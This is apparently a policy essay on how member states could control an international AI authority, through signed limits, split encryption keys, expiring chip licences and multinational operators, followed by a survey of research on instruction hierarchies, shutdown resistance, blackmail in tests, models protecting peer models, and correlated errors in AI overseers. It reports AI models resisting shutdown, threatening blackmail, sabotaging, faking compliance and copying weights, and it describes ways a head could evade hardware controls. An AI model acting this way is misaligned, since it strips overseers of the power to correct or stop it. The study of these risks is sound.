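The founders could instead build a single system and train it to respect limits set by each state. They would first agree on a model spec, a document describing how the system should behave and whose instructions take priority. The mandate would take priority over the states' limits, and those limits over the head's tasks. Each state would file its limits in a register and sign them with a digital key so that the head could not forge an entry. The authority would train the system to check the register before acting, to decline any task that broke a limit, and to notify all five governments whenever it declined one.

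E has filed a limit that forbids shutting down any data centre on its territory without a council finding. If the training worked, the system checks for a finding on Monday morning, finds none, and refuses the order. The governments hear about the order within minutes. A national officer with a red card could hardly protect E better, and E's safety no longer depends on whether officials in A or B are brave enough to refuse.

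The head can try to deceive the system, for example by claiming that the council met in secret, or that the target is only a replica for a drill. The system could require the council's digital signature on a finding, but it has no equally simple way to confirm that an operation is only a drill. Experiments are needed to measure how well models keep to their instructions under such pressure.

A more patient head would retrain the system first. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) of text. Retraining a trillion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors only for training runs of more than 10²² operations, so the head could use 16 times as much computing without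 needing approval.

Scher and colleagues set that limit to stop people from creating more capable models, so it would miss a small change of loyalty. An authority worried about loyalty would have to control every change to the weights, however small. It might let its chips run only a version that enough member states had tested and signed. Forethought would require two-thirds of the votes and at least two-thirds of the founding members to approve constraints on the model spec, but that agreement would not be enough, because a head with access to the weights could ignore the spec.

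Forethought also proposes that those constraints prevent the system from being loyal to any single country or person. Its system would therefore be less like a lent battalion and more like the guards that Trygve Lie proposed in 1948, who would have taken no instructions from any government. The founding members would keep control through the encryption keys and the data centres. The two approaches are compatible. A system could obey E's limit because the treaty gives E the right to set one, without favouring E in anything else.

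States could also abuse the register. If E had banned all inspections of its data centres, the system would follow that limit too. The council could review each limit before accepting it, as the 2015 panel on peace operations wanted the UN to do with caveats. But even a reasonable limit could do harm in an emergency, as happened at Meymaneh.

### A key split five ways

No state can take back its share of a single system, but the states can prevent anyone from using the system's weights without their consent. The authority encrypts the weights, then divides the key among the five states so that any three can reconstruct it. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key this way, based on the fact that three points determine a parabola.

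Say the key is the number 42. The founders pick a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at 42, such as y = 42 + 5x + 2x², choosing the 5 and the 2 at random. Each state receives one point on it:

| State | x | y (the state's share) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 49 |
| B | 2 | 60 |
| C | 3 | 75 |
| D | 4 | 94 |
| E | 5 | 117 |

The founders then destroy the formula and their copy of the key. A, B and C can later recover the key by pooling their shares, because only one parabola passes through their three points, and it crosses the axis at 3 × 49 − 3 × 60 + 75 = 42. Any other three states get the same answer with different multipliers. A and B cannot recover the key alone, because parabolas through their two points can cross the axis at any height. Real keys are much longer, and the real method keeps only the remainders after division by a large prime number, so that two shares reveal nothing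 about the key.

With this rule, any three states can keep the weights locked by refusing to cooperate. Any three can also unlock them without telling the other two, so A, B and C might run the system for themselves if they had a copy of the encrypted file. Requiring four shares would make this harder, but it would let any two states keep the weights locked. If three states destroy their shares, nobody can ever unlock that encrypted copy again, whereas a state that withdraws a battalion can send it back.

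On Monday, however, the split key does not help E. The systems are already running, so at least three states must have helped to unlock the weights, which the authority's computers now hold in usable form. E and the states that side with it could refuse to unlock them after the next restart, but the head will avoid restarting the systems.

The head might also copy the unlocked weights and never need the key again. A trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total and cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored, because a training run as large as the ones they want to ban would take about two years on it. Such a cluster could do only a small part of the authority's normal work, but it might be enough to shut down E's data centre.

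The best reply is to unlock the weights only inside sealed chips, so that no person or ordinary computer holds a usable copy. This depends on the enclosures that Petrie, Aarne and their colleagues propose. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a model. They suggest testing about one in every thousand finished devices very thoroughly. If someone slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, this test would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, but if there were only ten, the chance would be 1 per cent. The test is therefore much better at detecting large-scale cheating than the theft of one set of weights. Aarne and Petrie also propose other safeguards, such as cameras in the factories and independent testing of every guarantee processor.

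Forethought proposes an AGI project that would split its model's weights among nine founding members, if this proves technically feasible. Unlocking the model would take two-thirds of them, or six, so any four could block it. This is meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once the project had created AGI. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could take most ordinary decisions alone, but it would be only one of the six founders needed to unlock the weights. Even with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, it would be one short.

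### Chips that need a fresh licence

A licence that expires can stop a system that is already running. Aarne and Petrie describe a version for rules that would apply to AI chips worldwide. The guarantee processor on each chip would have a clock and could recognise the digital signatures of the approver states. All of these states would have to sign each new set of rules, which would last for a fixed period such as three months. If the rules expired before anyone installed a replacement, the chip would lock.

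The five states could license the authority's own chips in the same way. They would sign a new licence every three months, and the chips would stop if too few states signed. A state could then withdraw its consent by not signing. This resembles an end date on a Security Council mandate, except that an expired licence would stop the chips from running.

Suppose the licence has seven weeks left on Monday morning. The chips carry out the head's order to attack E's data centre, which goes offline before noon. E then shows the other governments what happened. If at least three of the five refuse to renew the licence, the head will lose the systems in seven weeks, apart from any copies on chips that need no licence. The licence did not protect the data centre, but it could still remove the person who ordered the attack. A head who expected this might not have given the order.

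The states would have to decide how many signatures a renewal needs. The table uses the same invented probabilities as before, with each state refusing to sign in 60 per cent of cases of abuse and 10 per cent of ordinary disputes.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that lock the chips | Abuse stopped (%) | Lawful work stopped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Five | 8 | Almost nothing |
| Three | Three | 68 | 0.9 |
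| Four | Two | 91 | 8 |
| Five | One | 99 | 41 |

After the attack, E would certainly refuse to sign. If a renewal needs three signatures, two of the other four states must also refuse in order to block it, and the chance of blocking it rises from 68 to 82 per cent. Requiring four signatures protects better against abuse, but with a dispute at every quarterly renewal, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year would be 29 per cent.

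A shorter licence would let the states remove an abusive head sooner. If it lasted one day, they could stop the systems by Tuesday, which would still be too late for E. They would also have to renew it 365 times a year, and a broken connection or a holiday in three capitals might halt lawful work. The founders could instead add an emergency stop to a longer licence. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the data centres, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might install switches that let either permanently shut off the other's chips. If one leader can use such a switch alone, it has the same fault as a force that any one contingent can stop.

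#### Rules that protect the head

Aarne and Petrie also discuss operating licences for particular devices, and suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough. This rule suits their aim of preventing governments from disabling one another's chips, because a device would stop only if all those states refused to sign. But if the same rule applied to the authority's own chips, one friendly government could keep the AI systems running for an abusive head of the authority.

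The draft treaty has a similar weakness. Its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can recall the technical body's Director-General only by consensus, so either country could keep a bad one in office until the four-year term ended. Each country can also veto the technical body's decisions, which makes blocking a single decision much easier than removing the Director-General.

#### Refusal as blackmail

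A state can refuse to sign for reasons unrelated to the authority. Suppose four signatures are necessary and two states say they will sign only if the others lower a tariff. If neither side gives in by Friday, the chips lock. Aarne and Petrie worry that approvers could hold the system hostage like this, and suggest letting a majority, or even one approver, extend the existing rules when the states can't agree on new ones. They also note that some people would welcome the leverage, because it could help weaker states demand a fair share of AI's benefits or more attention to safety.

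The threat would be less powerful if some functions still worked after a licence expired. Aarne and Petrie propose that a chip could revert to a restrictive set of baseline rules. For the authority, this might mean that monitoring continued while the power to shut down data centres lapsed. The states could then refuse to renew the licence without stopping every inspection at once, and C and D would have less to bargain with. But the chip would have to distinguish monitoring from an attack, and Aarne and Petrie think a chip could hardly establish that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

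A state that had secretly found a way around the mechanism would have an even stronger reason to refuse, because its own chips would keep running while everyone else's locked.

#### Secret licences and hidden flaws

The head's allies might also sign a licence that the others don't know about. Say the members agree to replace the old licence with a stricter one, but three of them secretly extend the old one for a hidden data centre. The chips there cannot detect that a newer licence exists, and the governments involved could explain the missing chips as a lost shipment. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarded device that numbers every signature in sequence, so that the device could not approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

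Whoever designs the licence mechanism could hide a flaw in it and use it to restrict another country's chips. For states that cannot agree on a common design, Aarne and Petrie propose fitting two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and having the device lock if their outputs differ. This would protect each bloc from flaws hidden by the other, but either could stop the chip by making its own processor give a different output. The arrangement is a form of dual key, with the same potential for wrongful stops as the one over Bosnia.

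### Leaving the authority

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice. During those months it would either hand control of its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to the Executive Council or make them permanently unusable.

This makes sense for a treaty against superintelligence, because a state that left with its chips might start building one. But a government that left in protest at an abusive authority would disarm itself while the authority kept its own systems. Founders who wanted withdrawal to restrain the authority's head would have to ensure that it took away something the head needs. For example, a departing state's refusal could count against every later licence, so that each departure brought the authority closer to a stop.

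As in peacekeeping, notice of withdrawal also gives an abusive leader time to prepare. The head of an AI authority could use that time to copy the weights, buy chips that need no licence, and train a replacement system that no member had approved.

### Operators from several countries

The founders could combine these designs. They might train one system to follow each state's limits, decrypt its weights only inside sealed chips, let those chips run only a version that the members had signed, and make the licence expire every three months. If the system refused an order and the authority's head retrained it, the chips would not run the altered version. If the head moved the weights to ordinary chips, the weights would still be encrypted.

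But these protections would all depend on the same sealed hardware. An engineer who learned to open the chips might remove the licence, extract the weights and run an altered version within a week. The ties would then fail together. The founders could reduce this risk by using chips of more than one design, but this would cost more, and a thief who wanted the weights would need to open only the weakest design.

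Until such hardware is trustworthy, the founders would have to rely on people. The draft treaty starts with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, because Scher and colleagues expect that owners could get around today's remote monitoring. An authority could go further and staff each data centre with operators from several member states, who would follow the authority's daily instructions but stay on their own governments' payrolls. It could also require operators of at least two nationalities to approve any change to the weights.

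These operators would serve under a dual chain of command in the original sense and would have the same weaknesses as UN contingents. They would probably not notice Monday's order, because a command to shut down a distant data centre takes a fraction of a second and looks like any other traffic. But once E's government had telephoned the other capitals, the operators could switch off the machines that afternoon, without waiting seven weeks for a licence to expire.

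## Experiments on whether AI systems would keep such a tie

Operators who can switch off a data centre do not need the AI system's cooperation, but the other designs for an AI authority depend partly on how the system behaves. A single system that honours every state's limits must keep to its order of priority when the authority's head wants something else. A state that recalls a system by telling it to stop needs it to obey. If each state lends its own system, a disguised order that fools one should not fool the rest. Researchers have tested all these behaviours in commercial AI models, though mostly to make products safer rather than to help governments share control.

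### Which instruction wins

Developers first needed an order of authority to stop AI systems from following instructions in text they were only meant to read. For example, an AI assistant reading someone's email might find a line telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Early language models often followed such instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed that OpenAI's models should rank instructions by their source. The "system message", written by the company that builds the application, ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then text from websites or other software. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it fits with the higher ones, and otherwise ignore or refuse it.

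"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model long since superseded, on invented conflicts between instructions. The model's defence against attempts to extract its system message improved by 63 per cent. It also became more than 30 per cent better at resisting "jailbreaks", prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training, although the new training included no examples of them. But it sometimes refused harmless requests. The equivalent error in an international authority would be a wrongful stop.

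In other models, the ranking could be weak. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 1,200 writing tasks, each with two incompatible formatting rules. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. Given only one rule, the models followed it in 75 to 91 per cent of cases. When two rules clashed, they followed the higher-ranking one in only 10 to 46 per cent of cases on average, depending on the model. Telling the models to always follow the higher-ranking rule usually helped, but the best result was only 64 per cent.

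The models also rarely mentioned that their instructions conflicted. One almost never did, and the highest rate for any model was only about a fifth of cases. This would be a serious fault in a system that was supposed to notify five governments whenever it declined a task. More encouragingly, when GPT-4o did point out a conflict, it almost never followed the lower-ranking rule.

In the version of the paper published in 2026, Geng and colleagues added that appeals to authority, expertise or consensus influenced the models more than the difference between system and user messages did. If this is still true of newer systems, they might give too much weight to what the head of an international authority says.

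All six models date from 2024, and training has improved since. OpenAI now puts a separate developer message between the system message and the user. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives safety policies as an example of system message content and product guidance as an example of what developers add. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to keep to this order while a second model tried to find instructions that would make it fail, then compared GPT-5-Mini before and after training.

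| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 benchmarks | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| People adapting their attacks to the model | 63.8 | 88.2 |
| System message against user | 84 | 95 |
| Developer against user | 83 | 95 |
| System message against developer | 86 | 86 |

The last row is the closest to a dispute between a member state and the authority's head, because the developer is a trusted party too. It is also the only row that did not improve. The training made the model slightly worse in ordinary use, where its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model in 66 per cent of comparisons, down from 71.

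A success rate of 88 per cent would be poor protection against a persistent head. If each of ten differently worded orders had an independent 12 per cent chance of being obeyed, the system would obey at least one 72 per cent of the time. But if the system notified the member states when it first refused, the head's first order would have to work, unless he could test orders on a private copy beforehand.

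Other models are less consistent. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a study from August 2026, tested eight models and found that some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for others the source of the instruction made no difference. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the source mattered more in larger models. The study also reports an experiment on a small Llama model that usually followed the user. The researchers could predict from its internal activity which side it would follow, and by adjusting that activity they raised its compliance with the system message from 13 to 53 per cent. The experiment covered only one model and four conflicts. If the method works more widely, states could check which side a system was about to take, but anyone with access to the weights might be able to change the outcome.

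### Several states with equal rank

Guo and colleagues define their order of priority precisely. The model starts with every possible response, takes the highest-ranking instruction, and discards the responses that break it. It then does the same with each lower instruction in turn, but ignores any instruction that would leave no response at all. If B is the set of responses still allowed and C is the set that satisfies the next instruction, the new set is

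B ∩ C, if that contains at least one response, and otherwise B.

In the design with one shared system, the mandate would rank first, then the states' limits, then the head's tasks. The limits of all five states would have the same rank, and the rule does not settle conflicts between instructions of the same rank.

This does little harm as long as the limits are prohibitions. If D forbids inspections at night and E forbids shutdowns without a council finding, the system can always satisfy both, whichever it reads first, if necessary by doing nothing.

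Equal rank becomes a problem if states can demand action as well as forbid it. Suppose D requires the system to report every suspicious shipment of chips to all the members, while E forbids it to share data about E's ports. When a suspicious shipment passes through one of those ports, the system cannot obey both states, and it will follow whichever instruction it happens to read first. The founders could avoid this by letting states only forbid actions, as governments do with caveats. But then a state in danger could not oblige the system to help unless the mandate already required it.

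*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that no published method had trained a model on more than three or four levels of authority, and sets up a problem with five. An AI authority might manage with four, counting the text its system reads during inspections as the lowest. The number of levels is therefore probably a smaller difficulty than ties within a level.

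### Why users and developers are poor stand-ins for governments

The hierarchy tests that *IH-Benchmark* (2026) surveys vary the type of rule, the language of the instruction and the number of privilege levels, among other things. They measure whether a model respects a ranking that has already been assigned. To test dual command, researchers would have to give a system an international superior and at least two governments, each with authority over different matters, and then let these superiors disagree about which of them had authority over a given task. Wallace, Geng, Guo and their colleagues didn't test this in their experiments.

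The conflicts in these experiments are also trivial, such as whether a blog post should have four sentences or ten. A model that is careless about capital letters might be much more careful about shutting down a data centre. It might also do worse than in these experiments, since Geng and colleagues tested only single exchanges, and an abusive head could argue with a system for weeks.

Guo and colleagues left out tasks that a computer program could not grade objectively. This is sensible for training, but it excludes most of what governments and commanders argue about. When General Loi refused orders in Mogadishu, the dispute was over what Italy had agreed to and what the mandate allowed. No program could have graded his refusal as right or wrong, and an AI system with a similar mandate would have to make the same kind of judgement.

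Users and governments also have different powers. A user who wants to override a developer can usually only write messages, whereas the head of an authority might control the system's training, its access to information, or its weights. A score of 94 per cent against hostile messages is no assurance about a system that the head has retrained. Guo and colleagues' success suggests that retraining can change a model's priorities quite effectively, which would help an abusive head as much as it helps OpenAI.

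### Accepting a shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that some models would interfere with their own shutdown to finish a task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the group's later study of thirteen models. The researchers gave each model a list of maths problems, and partway through warned it that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

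The models had a task and no reason to think a shutdown should interrupt it. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. It fell to 2 per cent in Grok 4 when the researchers gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) reports the results of 1,000 runs under each condition.

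| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once (%) |
|---|---|
| To solve the problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7 |
| That a shutdown message might come and it must comply | 84 |
| That complying took precedence over everything else, and how to comply | 100 |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100 |
| To shut down only after it had finished the problems | 100 |

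Under this strict measure, a run counted as a failure if the model did anything before complying, such as trying to save its work, so the 7 per cent is not comparable with Palisade's figures. The clearer instructions also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive.

Gemini's written reasoning supports this. When it failed to comply, it usually wrote that it had to finish its task or save its progress. In many of these runs it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle, so the test may not show what the model would do if it treated the shutdown as real.

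Some readers of the DeepMind post were not reassured. One argued that the models had worked out that avoiding shutdown would help them finish their task, but had given explicit instructions more weight. On this view, developers can forbid each kind of obstruction they think of, but more capable systems will find others. A contributor to the experiment replied that the problem is much easier to solve if developers can state an overriding rule in plain language and models obey it.

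For an AI authority, the second view is somewhat persuasive, because the founders would know in advance that they wanted a power of recall and could put it at the top of the system's instructions. But they might word it badly. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's, even when DeepMind tested them in its own version of the experiment. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that DeepMind's wording would work everywhere.

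Even if a system never fails in 1,000 runs, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent rather than zero, so an authority running 10,000 copies might still find that up to 30 resist.

Thorstad thinks Palisade's results are weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. Palisade used only one task, a harmless one, and most of the resistance that continued after the instructions were made clearer came from a single model. He also cites the DeepMind results. These are good reasons not to predict catastrophe from maths problems. But member states would need positive evidence that recall works, and the same limits make the successful shutdowns weak evidence of that.

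Unclear instructions may not explain all of this behaviour. Thorstad also describes an experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair. A comment on the DeepMind post quotes a finding by Anthropic, Claude's developer, that most models it tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have the same aims. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from self-preservation, poor reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

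The DeepMind experiment also lacked a second superior, since the same user asked Gemini to solve the maths problems and told it to accept a shutdown. In an international authority, the head would assign the tasks and the member states would order the recall. An abusive head would presumably order the system to carry on, so a recall would test whether the system put the member states' orders above the head's, as well as whether it was willing to stop. A licence that locks the chips would not need the system's agreement, unless the system had already helped to move its weights elsewhere.

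### Models that protect other models

If systems worked together to avoid being stopped, lending them separately would protect the states less. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, describes tests of eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers. The researchers gave each model a task and told it about its past dealings with another model. All eight sometimes acted to keep the other model from being shut down, although nobody had asked them to. They put deliberate errors in their answers, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to comply, or tried to copy the other model's weights elsewhere. They did so more often when the other model had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99 per cent.

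Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a separate Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation nearly disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Dawn Song, one of the researchers behind the peer-preservation tests, told Fortune that her team's prompts did not stress it either, so the explanation that works well for the maths problems may not work here. The models might still have been following patterns from stories and other text about loyalty, without any stable aim of protecting each other. But a state trying to recall a system would care less about the motive than about whether the shutdown goes through.

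In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated and acted together, though all of them belonged to one developer. Systems lent by different states might have less in common, or they might cooperate just as readily after working together for a year. The states could reduce the danger by giving no system a way to delay another's shutdown. Their inspections would be harder to protect, because a system checking another state's system might report falsely in the other's favour.

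### Shared mistakes

Lent AI systems can also fail together without communicating, if the same disguised order fools them all. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models from one public leaderboard on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

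Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On the smaller leaderboard, a shared company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. On the larger leaderboard, company and design mattered more than accuracy.

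Kim and colleagues also found that a model from Google and one from the firm Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public link between the two models. A small state that rented a system could unknowingly get one that makes the same mistakes as another member's, if the supplier had built it on a model that member already used.

A hiring simulation shows how much shared judgements can weaken a group of separate decisions. Twenty firms each interviewed their top-ranked quarter of applicants. If every firm ranked applicants at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. Some of that difference is legitimate, because weak applicants should do badly with every firm. Similarly, AI systems should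 all refuse a clearly abusive order, so their agreement is dangerous only if they all accept one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, try to separate such overlap from the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they will match on 82 per cent. If they actually match on 91 per cent, that is halfway from 82 to 100, so they score 0.5 on the simple measure the researchers started from. The researchers' own version also accounts for how likely each model is to give each wrong answer. By this measure, leading models' mistakes have become more similar as the models have become more capable.

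This also affects states that want AI systems to check one another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark answers from 39 others, and all nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. Goel and colleagues still found this tendency after controlling for accuracy, and it appeared in models from American, Chinese and French companies. If one state's system reviewed the log of another state's tasks, it might therefore miss errors that it would have made itself.

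Still, mistakes in multiple-choice tests are only indirect evidence about obedience. Two systems might give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question even if one state had trained its system to refuse an order and another had trained its system to accept it. Shared mistakes are more worrying when both systems try to apply the mandate but neither detects that a disguised task is part of an attack.

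If a shutdown needs three of four lent systems to carry it out, and each has the invented refusal rate of 60 per cent, an abusive order is stopped in 82 per cent of cases, provided that the systems fail independently. If all four always succeed or fail together, they in effect make one decision, like states that vote in a bloc, and the figure drops to 60 per cent, the same as with one system.

Before accepting the systems, the founders could measure this by giving all four the same 100 disguised orders. If each system missed ten independently of the others, on average fewer than one order would get past three or more systems. If all four missed the same ten, the authority's head could use any of those ten to shut down a data centre.
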